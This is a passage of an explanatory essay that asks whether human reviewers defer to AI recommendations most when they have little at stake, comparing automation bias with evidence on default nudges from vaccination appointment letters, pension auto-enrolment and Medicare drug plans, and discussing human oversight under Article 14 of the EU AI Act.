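# Do human reviewers defer to AI most when they have little at stake? A comparison with default nudges

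## Default nudges, automation bias and the proposed link

A default is the option that takes effect if the person deciding does nothing. People often keep the default, which is why governments and employers use defaults to raise enrolment in organ donor registers and pension plans. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, or to miss what the system did not flag. It has long been documented in aviation, and is now a practical concern wherever organisations rely on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. In both cases, a person goes along with an option that came from somewhere else. If the two also share their causes, findings about when defaults work should help predict when people accept wrong advice from an AI.

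A health authority might send a resident a letter giving the day, time and clinic of a vaccination appointment it has already booked for her. She can go, ask for another time, or throw the letter away. If she does nothing, the booking stands, but she still has to turn up to be vaccinated.

An insurance clerk, for example, opens a claim for water damage, and an AI system recommends a payment of 400 euros. She can press "approve" under the figure, which takes a second, or she can read the documents, work out her own figure and enter a correction, which takes twenty minutes. She is a reviewer, meaning a person who sees an AI output and can accept, correct or reject it.

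Both women can refuse, but going along is easier. One difference is that the resident is deciding about her own health, while the clerk is deciding about a stranger's money.

### Defaults and nudges

The letter is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour in a predictable direction while keeping every option available at about the same price. People must be able to ignore a nudge with little effort or expense, so a health authority can nudge by mailing out appointments but not by fining people who stay away. Setting a default is probably the best-known nudge.

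The default effect is the change in how often people choose an option when it becomes the default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, measured it as the difference between an opt-out condition, in which the option applies unless the person declines it, and an opt-in condition, in which it applies only if the person asks for it. The two can differ by a single word. For example, one organ donation form asks people to tick a box if they want to be donors, and another asks them to tick it if they don't. The percentage of people who sign up is in the high nineties in opt-out countries and far lower in opt-in countries. These countries also differ in other ways, so the paper's pooled figures are a better guide to the size of the effect. Across 58 comparisons the average effect was considerable, and in the 38 with a yes-or-no outcome the opt-out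 version raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. But ten of the 58 showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Because the results vary so much, it would be useful to have a theory of where defaults are strong and where they are weak.

The share of people who keep the default is not enough to measure the default effect, because some of them would have chosen the same option anyway. If 90 of 100 residents attend their pre-booked appointments, and 85 of those 90 would have booked one anyway, the default effect is five percentage points.

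### Two kinds of error

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes automation bias as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when better, contradictory information is available. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that this bias leads to two kinds of error wherever decision aids are imperfect.

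A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the AI system overvalues the water damage, and the clerk approves the payment without opening the documents that would show the mistake. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert. Suppose the insurer's software also flags suspected fraud but misses a forged receipt. The clerk never looks at the receipt, though she would have noticed the forgery if she had been working without the software. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because the file contains no recommendation to compare with the truth.

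Deference is accepting an AI recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, and overreliance is accepting one that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as behavior, which distinguishes it from trust, a state of mind. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a clerk with a low opinion of the software may still approve its figures to get through the pile. Low stakes could therefore explain overreliance even when the reviewer does not believe the AI, which matters for the comparison with defaults.

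### Measuring overreliance

A high acceptance rate is not evidence of automation bias, because accepting correct advice is sensible. In an invented example, an AI recommends the right answer to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 10. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation gives the opposite answer. Four reviewers with different habits would fare as follows.

| Reviewer's habit | Recommendations accepted (of 100) | Wrong ones accepted (of 10) | Right ones rejected (of 90) | Correct final decisions |
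|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks with care | 90 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90 | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| Rejects at the slightest doubt | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The careful reviewer and the random one accept the same number of recommendations, so an employer who monitored only the acceptance rate could not tell them apart. But the careful reviewer removes most of the AI's errors, while the random one makes the results worse than they would be with no reviewer.

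Counting only accepted errors would also be misleading. The reviewer who rejects at the slightest doubt never accepts a wrong recommendation, but she has the worst record of the four because she rejects 30 correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues call this underreliance, and some researchers study it under the name algorithm aversion. It is therefore more useful to measure both how often a reviewer accepts wrong advice and how often she rejects correct advice. Both rates would be close to zero under what Romeo and Conti call appropriate reliance, which means using the system when it is accurate and setting it aside when it is not.

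The acceptance rate becomes less informative about reviewers as AI systems improve. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, a flawless reviewer accepts 99 recommendations and a reviewer who reads nothing accepts 100. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors. An organisation that looks only at its ordinary caseload may wait a long time for enough wrong recommendations to learn anything about its reviewers.

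The complication that came up with the vaccination letter applies here too, because some people would have made the same mistake without any advice. Say a reviewer accepts 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations, but would have made the same error in 3 of those 10 cases on her own. The advice then accounts for 5 of the errors, not 8. A study that has no group working without the AI cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the difficulty of the cases. The unaided group serves the same purpose as the opt-in condition in research on defaults, which makes the two literatures comparable.

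All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but outside the laboratory often nobody does. For example, nobody can look up which of two job applicants a company should have hired. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that for many decisions under human oversight, it is hard, perhaps impossible, to say what the unbiased outcome would have been, which makes automation bias difficult to prove in any given workplace.

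### From the vaccination letter to the approve button

The proposed link between the two fields starts from a study of Sweden's Covid-19 vaccinations, in which Bonander, Ekman and Jakobsson (2023), in *When do Default Nudges Work?*, found a stronger response among teenagers than among people in their fifties and concluded that nudges work better for choices "that are not meaningful to the individual". Applied to people who review AI outputs, the idea becomes an argument with three premises:

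1. Default effects are largest where the choice matters little to the person choosing.
2. An AI recommendation works as a default for the reviewer who sees it.
3. Reviewers differ in their personal stake in the way that people offered a vaccine do.

*Conclusion:* overreliance is greatest among reviewers who have little personal stake in the decision.

Personal stake here means what the person deciding gains or loses by the decision, in health, money, reputation or blame.

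The reasoning has some intuitive force. A person who cares a great deal whether she gets a vaccine will probably have decided before the letter arrives, so the letter changes little. A person who is nearly indifferent may get the vaccine just because she doesn't have to arrange an appointment. Similarly, if a wrong payment has no consequences for the clerk, she gains nothing from twenty minutes of checking, so she presses the button. The idea also fits existing models of reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier work in which the decision to rely on a system depends on how accurate the user thinks the system is, how accurate she thinks she would be herself, and what she expects to follow from a right or a wrong result, which includes what she has at stake.

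However, each premise could be wrong. The pattern in default effects might hold only for one vaccine and two age groups. AI recommendations also differ from defaults. The resident's booking stands if she does nothing, whereas the clerk has to press something. The clerk's screen also shows a judgment about the particular claim, which may well be correct, while an appointment date contains no such judgment. The comparison of stakes is perhaps the weakest part, because the person who gets the vaccine lives with the result, while the clerk can have very little at stake in a case that matters a great deal to the claimant.

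The premises also don't establish the conclusion. Together, they predict that reviewers with little at stake will defer more, but deference does harm only when the recommendation is wrong. If indifferent reviewers approve routine cases with little checking and save their effort for the few that look odd, they could defer more than their colleagues without overrelying more. To predict more overreliance, we must also assume that reviewers who check less catch fewer errors. That is plausible, but it depends on how well people can spot a doubtful case at a glance.

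Even if AI recommendations have nothing in common with defaults, reviewers with little to lose may still overrely on them because checking is work. Factors other than stakes could also explain overreliance. In the earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise, the main factors are the user's experience, confidence and disposition to trust, along with workload, time pressure and the difficulty of verifying what the system did. Their summary does not include what the user stands to lose. If the difficulty of checking explains most of the variation in overreliance, a reviewer with a great deal at stake but no practical way to verify the output will overrely too.

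### Why the answer matters for human review

Legislators and companies often rely on human reviewers to catch AI errors, but this works only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If reviewers defer because they have little at stake, the remedy would be to give them more to gain by catching errors or more to lose by missing them. If low stakes are not the cause, penalties for missed errors may make reviewers anxious without improving their decisions, and employers would do better to spend money on making cases easier to check.

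The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including certain systems for education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that supply the systems) must enable overseers to understand what a system can and cannot do, to override or reverse its output, and to stop it. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output, which the text calls "automation bias". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

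Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act and, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first cognitive bias named in any EU norm. They see a mismatch in how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and appoints its overseers. Psychological research traces the bias partly to motivation and the organisation of work, over which the provider has little control. A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still have no reason to check the file. Her personal stake depends largely on the deployer, since her employer decides what happens to her when she lets an error through.

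These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because they are used in an area listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU product rules in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems put on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

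## Whether vaccine defaults work best when the choice matters little

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from one comparison of teenagers with people in their fifties in a single Swedish region. Other researchers have measured the effect of pre-booked vaccination appointments in Austria, Italy and the United States, and one team re-examined the effect of the same Swedish letters using individual health records. Their results suggest that the personal stake is only part of the explanation, and perhaps not the main part.

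### Uppsala's pre-booked appointments

In 2021, most of Sweden's 21 regions had residents book their own Covid-19 vaccinations by phone or online. The Region of Uppsala instead posted letters with a pre-booked appointment to residents aged 50 and over, and later to those aged 16 and 17. Nearly everyone aged 18 to 49 had to book their own appointment.

Bonander and colleagues used these letters to compare two groups, one with much more reason to want the vaccine than the other. By one estimate they cite, a Covid-19 infection was over 400 times as likely to kill a person in their fifties as a person aged 19 or younger. Other estimates put the difference at about 100 times. The letters went out in May to people in their fifties and in July to the teenagers, so both groups chose during the virus's low season. If defaults work best on people with little reason to care, the letters should have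 had a larger effect on the teenagers.

To measure the effect, the researchers had to estimate how many people in Uppsala would have taken the vaccine without a letter. The average of the other regions is a poor guide because Uppsala differs from them. For example, 18% of its residents have at least three years of higher education, compared with 14% elsewhere. The researchers therefore used the synthetic control method to build a stand-in for Uppsala, a weighted average of other regions that resembled it as closely as possible before the letters went out. They chose the weights to match Uppsala on earlier vaccination rates and eight characteristics, including education, the share of foreign-born residents and trust in how the health service had handled the pandemic. No teenagers had taken the vaccine before the letters went out, so for that group they used the earlier rates of 18- to 29-year-olds.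 Östergötland received more than half of the weight in the teenagers' stand-in. The estimated effect is the gap in vaccination rates that opened between Uppsala and its stand-in after the letters.

By mid-November 2021, 84.5% of Uppsala's 16- and 17-year-olds had taken the vaccine, compared with 72.8% in the stand-in, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. Among people aged 50 to 59, the figures were 93.3% and 89.6%, a gap of 3.6 points when calculated from unrounded figures.

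Gaps like these can also arise by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They pretended that each of the other 20 regions had sent letters, built a stand-in for it in the same way, and measured the gap. For the teenagers, Uppsala's gap was the largest of the 21, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. For people in their fifties, it ranked third, which gives a p-value of 3/21, or 0.143. The researchers then tried 14 different ways of including earlier vaccination rates in the calculation. Uppsala's gap was the largest in all 14 for the teenagers, but in only one for people in their fifties.

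The premise depends on the effect differing between the age groups, which is less certain than the effect on teenagers. A clear effect in one group and an uncertain effect in the other do not establish a difference. When Bonander and colleagues tested the difference directly, Uppsala ranked second among the 21 regions, for a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although with so few regions only first place would have fallen below it.

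The paper's summary also goes too far in reporting no response among people in their fifties. In a simpler comparison of eight Uppsala municipalities with eight just across the border, this age group's vaccination rate was 3.6 percentage points higher in Uppsala (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.9). The comparison does not adjust for other differences between the municipalities, but it gives no reason to think the effect was zero.

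### How much room each group had to rise

A letter can change the outcome only for someone who would otherwise have gone without the vaccine. There were far fewer such people among those in their fifties, so a letter could have raised their rate by at most 10.4 points, which is less than 11.7. The table shows the effect on two scales that account for this limit.

| | Ages 16–17 | Ages 50–59 |
|---|---|---|
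| Vaccinated without letters (stand-in) | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Vaccinated with letters (Uppsala) | 84.5% | 93.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Unvaccinated without letters | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| Gain as a share of the unvaccinated | 43% | 35% |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The letters raised vaccination rates by more than three times as many percentage points among teenagers as among people in their fifties. But of those who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated, about 43% of the teenagers and about 35% of the people in their fifties got vaccinated because of the letters, which is a much smaller difference. The number of vaccinated people for every unvaccinated one rose from 2.7 to 5.5 among teenagers and from 8.6 to 13.9 among people in their fifties, so the odds ratios are about 2.0 and 1.6.

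Percentage points are the best scale for a health authority that wants to know how many extra people a letter will bring in. The premise is about how strongly a default influences a person, given what she has at stake, and for that the share of the remaining unvaccinated seems more appropriate. This scale is also imperfect, because the last 10% probably include more people who would refuse whatever the letter offered. The 35% is also no more certain than the 3.6 points behind it. The data give little reason to think the two groups responded very differently, but they do not show that the groups responded equally.

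The lack of room may itself result from the high stakes. People in their fifties had good reason to want the vaccine, so most would have booked it themselves. A high stake can make a default less effective in this way only when the default is what a motivated person would choose anyway. When an AI recommendation is wrong, a motivated reviewer would have to go against it. Uppsala's letters offered people in their fifties something most of them wanted, so their small response is not evidence that a high stake helps people resist a bad default.

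### Other differences between teenagers and people in their fifties

Teenagers and older people differ in more than their risk from the virus. Bonander and colleagues note that older people may be more attentive for reasons unrelated to the importance of the vaccine. The teenagers may also have felt pressure from others to help stop the spread, even though they had little to gain. The researchers say that their data cannot separate these influences. Teenagers may also have less experience of booking medical appointments, in which case the letter saved them more trouble.

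Bonander and colleagues' other main caveat is about who makes the booking. When people book for themselves, the popular times fill up, and some are reluctant to take the times that are left. Leaving work in the middle of the day also looks better if the health authority chose the time. They think this could explain whatever small effect there was among people in their fifties. If so, the default itself did even less for that group, which would support their conclusion.

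Comparing people of about the same age who face different risks would be more informative. *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics* (Varotsis, Hammar and colleagues, including Bonander, 2025) did this with register data on 96,194 Uppsala residents born between 1962 and 1981. Residents born in 1971 or earlier received an appointment letter, and those born later received a short text message asking them to book. The study used a regression discontinuity design. People born just before and just after the cut-off should be alike in nearly every other way, so a jump in vaccination at that birth year is good evidence that the letters worked.

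Vaccination rates jumped at the cut-off. Within 90 days of the date when their age group could start booking, people on the letter side had a rate 1.97 percentage points higher, from a base of 91.95%. The odds ratio was 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.53), while in two neighbouring counties it was close to 1 at the same birth year. Among the 66,444 people who had not taken the vaccine before booking opened, the gain was 3.5 percentage points. So the letters raised vaccination among people of about 50, even against a comparison group that had received a prompt. Part of the effect may come from the form of the message, since the letter had about 260 words and the text message about 24.

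Varotsis and colleagues also split the sample by medical risk, using records of conditions that make severe Covid-19 more likely. The odds ratio was 1.27 for people at high risk and 1.31 for people at low risk. If low stakes made people much more responsive to a default, the ratio should have been clearly higher in the low-risk group. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate difference, and the researchers did not test for one. A second statistical method confirmed the effect only for the low-risk group. Many people at high risk could also book from early May, before the letters took effect, so some had already acted. The result is weak evidence against the premise, but splitting people by medical risk measures the stake more directly than comparing teenagers with their parents' generation.

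### Austria's late holdouts

In December 2021, several Austrian states mailed vaccination appointments to adults who had not had a Covid-19 vaccine. Moeller, Halla and Thomas (2026), in *Pre-Booked Vaccination Appointments as a Nudge*, followed 451,103 of these people in administrative records. They compared three states that sent letters with two that did not, and looked at how vaccination changed around each person's appointment date. This difference-in-differences design assumes that, without the letters, vaccination would have followed the same trend in both groups of states. Their trends were similar beforehand.

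The probability of vaccination rose by 0.8 percentage points on the day of the appointment, or 8 more people for every 1,000 appointments. This increase is small in absolute terms but large compared with the average daily rate of 0.35%. The researchers followed vaccination for 99 days and found no later dip, so the letters did not just bring forward vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

Their comparison of subgroups covers only Upper Austria, where they had the most precise appointment dates.

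| Comparison | Rise on the appointment day, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Age | youngest group 0.7; ages 40–59 1.6; over 59 2.7 |
| Income | top quarter 0.4; middle half 1.1; bottom quarter 1.6 |
| Education | university 0.5; medium 1.2; compulsory only 2.1 |
| Country of birth | Austria 0.9; abroad 1.9 |
| Recent local infections | high 1.0; low 1.2 |
| Local vote for a vaccine-sceptical party | high 0.8; low 1.6 |

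The age pattern is the reverse of Uppsala's. People over 59 were most at risk from the virus, yet they responded almost four times as strongly as the youngest group. The effect also did not vary with the local infection rate, although vaccination presumably mattered more where the virus was spreading. This second result is weaker evidence because residents may not have known how their municipality compared with others.

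Moeller and colleagues conclude that the appointments worked by removing practical obstacles. People with little education, a low income or a foreign background may find it harder to learn where to go, choose a time and book. The letter spared them these steps. It could do much less for people who had decided that the vaccine was dangerous, which would explain why the effect was half as large where the sceptical party was strong.

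The scepticism result is less secure than the age result. The researchers did not register this comparison in advance, and when they analysed all the characteristics together, the difference weakened (p = 0.07) while the age differences remained clear. The party's vote share also describes a municipality rather than the person who received the letter. The letter gave five reasons to take the vaccine, so part of the response may be due to those reasons rather than the appointment. Among 708 people who had also answered a health survey, those who reported poor health responded less than the rest, a small result that favours the original premise.

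The Austrian and Uppsala samples are very different, so the Austrian result does not simply refute the Uppsala one. Uppsala's letters arrived when each age group first became eligible, and many recipients would have booked within weeks anyway. By December 2021, any Austrian adult could get a free vaccine, often without an appointment. A sixty-five-year-old who was worried about the virus and able to arrange a visit would probably have been vaccinated months earlier. People who were still unvaccinated had often run into obstacles, rejected the vaccine or decided that their own risk was small. A retired man who has ignored the vaccine for most of a year may care less about it than a worried student does, so age is a poor measure of how much the choice mattered to people in this sample.

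Vaccination had plenty of room to rise in the Austrian sample, since everyone in it started out unvaccinated. The 2.7-point rise therefore means that the letters brought in 2.7% of the unvaccinated people over 59 on the appointed day.

In an Italian experiment, Tentori, Pighin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 unvaccinated adults aged 50 to 59, the same ages as Uppsala's older group, to receive either a vaccination appointment or an invitation to make one (*Nudging COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake by Changing the Default*, 2022). Of those given appointments, 13.1% took the vaccine, against 9.9% of those invited to make one. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (2023), a systematic review, gives the odds ratio as 1.37 over 19 days, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.81. Tentori and colleagues infer that many of the people who remained unvaccinated tended towards inaction and did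 not hold firm beliefs against vaccination.

Because the Italian study assigned people at random, it is the best evidence that a default can move people in their fifties even when the disease is a real danger to them. It had no younger group, so it can't show whether teenagers would have responded more. Its gain of 3.2 percentage points is close to the 3.6 estimated for Uppsala, but this is probably a coincidence, because the Italian appointments brought in only about one in 28 of those who would otherwise have stayed away, compared with an estimated one in three in Uppsala.

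A Japanese study covers a wider range of ages. Takebayashi, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?*, report that 88.7% of 20- to 64-year-olds got a first dose in a city that booked appointments for them. In eight other cities in the same prefecture, where residents booked for themselves, the rates ranged from 72.7% to 83.2%. Because only one city booked appointments for its residents, something else about that city, such as an energetic mayor, could easily explain the difference.

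### Obstacles or indifference

People may go along with a pre-booked vaccination for one of two reasons. They may be indifferent to having the vaccine and so leave the booking as it is, or they may want it, but not enough to arrange it themselves.

An invented example shows how the second explanation could account for both Sweden and Austria. Suppose each person goes if the vaccine is worth more to her, in euros, than the trouble involved. The letter removes the trouble of booking but not of attending.

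| Person | Worth of the vaccine | Trouble of booking | Trouble of attending | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55-year-old who often books online | 50 | 10 | 10 | goes | goes |
| 17-year-old at low risk | 15 | 10 | 10 | stays away | goes |
| 65-year-old without internet access | 50 | 60 | 10 | stays away | goes |
| Person who does not care either way | 0 | 10 | 10 | stays away | stays away |
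| Convinced opponent | −50 | 10 | 10 | stays away | stays away |

The letter changes the outcome for the teenager, who has little to gain, and for the 65-year-old, who has a lot to gain but faces a large obstacle. It changes nothing for the 55-year-old, who would have gone anyway. The stake matters here only relative to the trouble the default removes. Defaults will look strongest among people with little at stake where booking is easy for everyone, but where booking is hard for some people, defaults may look strongest among them, however much they have at stake.

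A person who does not care whether she gets vaccinated keeps a booked appointment but does not attend, because attending takes effort. Something like this happened in a trial by Chapman, Li and colleagues (2016), *Default clinic appointments promote influenza vaccination uptake without a displacement effect*. The trial randomly assigned 886 patients of a New Jersey medical practice to receive a booked flu-shot appointment, an invitation to book, or no letter. Of the 295 patients with a booked appointment, 131 cancelled, 117 neither cancelled nor came, and 47 (16%) came to the flu clinic, compared with 5% of the patients who received an invitation and 2% of those who received no letter. Because patients could not get a flu shot by doing nothing, complete indifference is a poor explanation for vaccinations that require a trip to a clinic.

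Chapman and colleagues also attribute the effect to saved effort. Booked appointments raised vaccination at the clinic where they were made but not during ordinary visits to the doctor, where it should also have risen if the booking had persuaded patients that flu shots were important. Across both settings, 27% of patients with a booked appointment had a flu shot, compared with 18% of those who received an invitation.

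In the same trial, the effect did not vary with age, other illnesses or previous flu vaccination. Influenza is more dangerous to old or ill people, so the effect should have been weaker on them if defaults work best when the choice matters little. But this comparison could have revealed only a large difference, because only 278 patients let the researchers look through their medical charts and only 62 people in the two groups that received letters had a shot at the flu clinic. An earlier trial by Chapman's team, published in 2010, found a similar overall effect among 478 university employees. At the campus clinic, 45% of those with a booked appointment had a flu shot, against 33% of those who had to book their own.

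A trial with much more at stake suggests that people may put off even an important choice. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* (Patel, Fogel and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,000 employees of an American health system who had not shown proof of Covid-19 vaccination. The employer had said it would suspend anyone who missed a deadline in November 2021. In October, half of the employees received text messages with a reserved vaccination date. Two weeks later, 36.3% of this group had met the requirement, compared with 31.8% of the others. In the last week before the deadline, the two groups were nearly level, at 47.2% and 47.7%.

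Even with the risk of suspension, the messages led employees to get vaccinated earlier, but those who had received no date caught up as the deadline approached. Patel and colleagues sent the control group no text messages, so some of the early gain may come from the reminder rather than the reserved date. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with a lot at stake ignore defaults. It better fits the idea that a default gets people to do sooner what they have been putting off, and that a large enough penalty eventually has the same effect.

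### Low importance and weak preference

Bonander and colleagues' summary describes the people most open to a nudge as those for whom the choice is not meaningful. Elsewhere, they describe a person who "has little reason to prefer one option over another". They draw on a model by Löfgren and Nordblom in which people pay less attention to decisions they consider unimportant. But the two descriptions don't always fit the same person, since someone can care a great deal about a choice without knowing which option is better, or have a firm preference about something that hardly matters.

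A seriously ill patient choosing between two treatments with very different side effects may be unable to say which she prefers, even though the choice is among the most important of her life. A healthy teenager may have almost nothing to gain from a vaccine and still refuse it because he hates needles. Defaults should influence the teenager more if they work best when the choice matters little, but the patient more if they work best when preferences are weak.

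The Uppsala results don't separate these possibilities, because the teenagers had less at stake than the other age group and perhaps also weaker views. The Austrian results are more useful. The default's effect halved where scepticism was common, which suggests that firm opposition matters, but it hardly changed with the local infection rate, a rough measure of the choice's importance. Neither measure is good enough to settle the question.

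Daicampi, Cesaro and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging healthcare workers*, compared flu vaccination in units of a large Italian hospital before and after staff in some units received letters with booked appointments. The letters raised uptake by 4.0 percentage points across all staff, with a gain of 4.5 points among nurses and zero among physicians. Daicampi and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been close to a ceiling, as they have higher vaccination rates and know more about the vaccine. However, only 36% of physicians in the units with letters were vaccinated, so there was plenty of room for an increase. Most physicians may already have made up their minds for or against the vaccine. But the confidence interval for physicians, from −10.0 to 10.1 points, is so wide that the letters may have worked as well on them as on nurses. The hospital also did not choose the units at random.

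In the most direct test of weak preferences, *How does nudging the COVID-19 vaccine play out*, de Ridder, Adriaanse and colleagues (2023) asked 884 unvaccinated Dutch adults aged 18 to 40 when they would like an imaginary vaccination appointment. For some participants, the form had the earliest option, "next week", already marked. Others saw a message about what most people chose, and a control group saw neither. Neither the marked option nor the message significantly changed people's choices.

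The researchers then looked only at the 425 participants who had not put their willingness to take the vaccine at either end of a 100-point scale. If a weak preference is enough to make people follow a default, the marked option should have worked on this group, but it did not. About half of them answered that they did not know yet. Doubt about an important choice may lead people to postpone it instead of taking the marked option.

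But de Ridder and colleagues point out that the choice was hypothetical, which probably matters a great deal. In Uppsala, the letter spared people a telephone call or a visit to a website, whereas a preselected answer in a questionnaire saves people only a click. If defaults work by removing obstacles, they should have very little effect in a survey like this, even among people with no firm preference. The null result is therefore evidence that a weak preference is not enough to make a default work, but it is not evidence against pre-booked appointments.

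The same limitation applies to a much larger survey, in which a default had a slightly negative effect. In *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support*, Banerjee, John and colleagues (2024) surveyed 24,303 people in the G7 countries about an imaginary booster campaign. Some read that they would have to call a clinic for an appointment. Others read that the government would enrol every adult automatically, the clinic would call them to arrange a convenient time, and they could opt out. Automatic enrolment lowered the stated intention to have the booster by 0.065 on a six-point scale. When participants also had to write their thoughts on the policy, the drop was 0.125.

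Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a backlash against the default. The effect is tiny, about 0.016 standard deviations, and asking people to reflect on the ordinary booking system lowered intentions by almost as much. Still, the result shows that describing a default can make people like the option less. The participants had to form an opinion about a policy, whereas a resident who gets a real letter can follow it without judging the health authority's methods. Surveys like these provide little evidence of how people behave when the default takes effect unless they act.

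The vaccination studies therefore support a narrower premise than the one in the argument. Defaults have little effect on people who would choose the same option anyway or who firmly reject it. For everyone else, the effect seems to depend on how much trouble the default saves compared with what the person expects to gain. A little trouble can decide the choice when the stake is low, but enough trouble can decide it even when the stake is high.

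A reviewer can also have a lot at stake without having a firm view of the case. A radiologist may care very much whether a scan shows cancer and still be unsure about a faint shadow that an AI system has marked as harmless. Conversely, an insurance clerk with nothing to lose may see at once that 400 euros is far too much for a damp patch on a wall.

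## Defaults in weighty choices and in choices made for other people

People often keep the default for retirement savings, drug insurance and end-of-life care, though all three involve far more than a trip to a clinic. This is surprising if, as the vaccination studies suggest, people weigh the trouble of acting against what they stand to gain. A default should then stop affecting their choices once enough money or health is at risk.

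### Retirement savings

In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Until then, employees had to sign up, decide how much of their pay to contribute and choose their investments. Now the company by default put 3% of a new employee's pay into a cautious money market fund unless she asked for something else. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one.

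The company dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time. But earlier hires who benefited only from that change participated at about the same rate as colleagues who had waited the full year (49.4% against 48.7%), so automatic enrolment probably explains nearly all of the rise.

What people did after joining is more relevant to overreliance. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 61% stayed in the plan with both the default 3% contribution and the default money market fund. Only about 1% of employees hired earlier had picked that combination. Some of the 61% would not have saved at all without the default, but it also changed the choices of people who would have saved anyway. Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had only drawn in non-savers, about 53% of the new employees would have been contributing at 3%, but 65% were. The other 12% would probably have joined on their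 own at a different rate, and most people who joined on their own contributed at least 6%. The default replaced a choice these employees would have made for themselves, as a wrong AI recommendation can, whereas the vaccination letters offered motivated people something they already wanted.

Among employees earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% kept the whole default, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. The first premise predicts this difference, because well-paid employees gain more from the plan's tax relief. But well-paid employees were also much more likely to have joined before enrolment became automatic, and they may know more about investing. Across groups defined by pay, age, sex and ethnicity, the share who had signed up under the old rule had a correlation of 0.94 with the share who moved away from the default under the new one. The difference between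 pay groups could therefore reflect firmer intentions or better knowledge as much as a larger stake.

A pension is important, but putting off a decision about it for a month costs little. After a year of service, the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of her pay. An employee earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% would then receive $600 a year from the company instead of the $1,200 she would get by contributing 6%. Most of the new employees had not yet worked there for a year, so they lost much less by doing nothing. The study shows that a default can shape an important choice, but not that a default still works when doing nothing is expensive from the first day.

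### Medicare drug plans

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, offers a harder test. People with low incomes can get a private drug plan for free, and for them the free plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. Medicare randomly assigns those who don't choose a plan to one of the free ones. The default therefore carries no information about which plan would suit the person, and it can be a bad one.

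In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) found that 84% of new members started in the plan Medicare had randomly assigned them. They could switch in any month, but after five years only 45% had ever actively chosen a plan.

The default also changes for some existing members. When a plan's premium rises above the government subsidy, Medicare moves the people it had assigned there to another plan chosen at random unless they object. The researchers compared plans just above the subsidy with plans just below it. About 97% of members changed plans when the default was to move, compared with fewer than 1% when the default was to stay. Some of those who moved could have kept their old plan for as little as $2 a month.

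Because Medicare picked the new plans at random, the researchers could measure the effect of a worse default. They ranked the plans available to each person by how many of that person's existing prescriptions each plan covered. People whose default was in the worst-fitting fifth cut their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for people with other defaults. Yet fewer than 7% of either group made an active choice, and the rates for the two groups differed by less than two percentage points.

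The researchers then looked at the tenth of people for whom the plans differed most. A default in the worst-fitting fifth reduced these people's drug spending by $1,112, while a default in the best-fitting fifth made no measurable difference. Of those given a worst-fitting default, 7.6% made an active choice, compared with 3.4% of those given a best-fitting one. The larger stake more than doubled the rate of active choice, but over 92% of the people with the most to lose still made no active choice.

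This is a problem for the explanation that fitted the vaccination studies best. In what Brot-Goldberg and colleagues call a frictional model, a person chooses actively only if

*v\** − *v*<sub>d</sub> > *c*,

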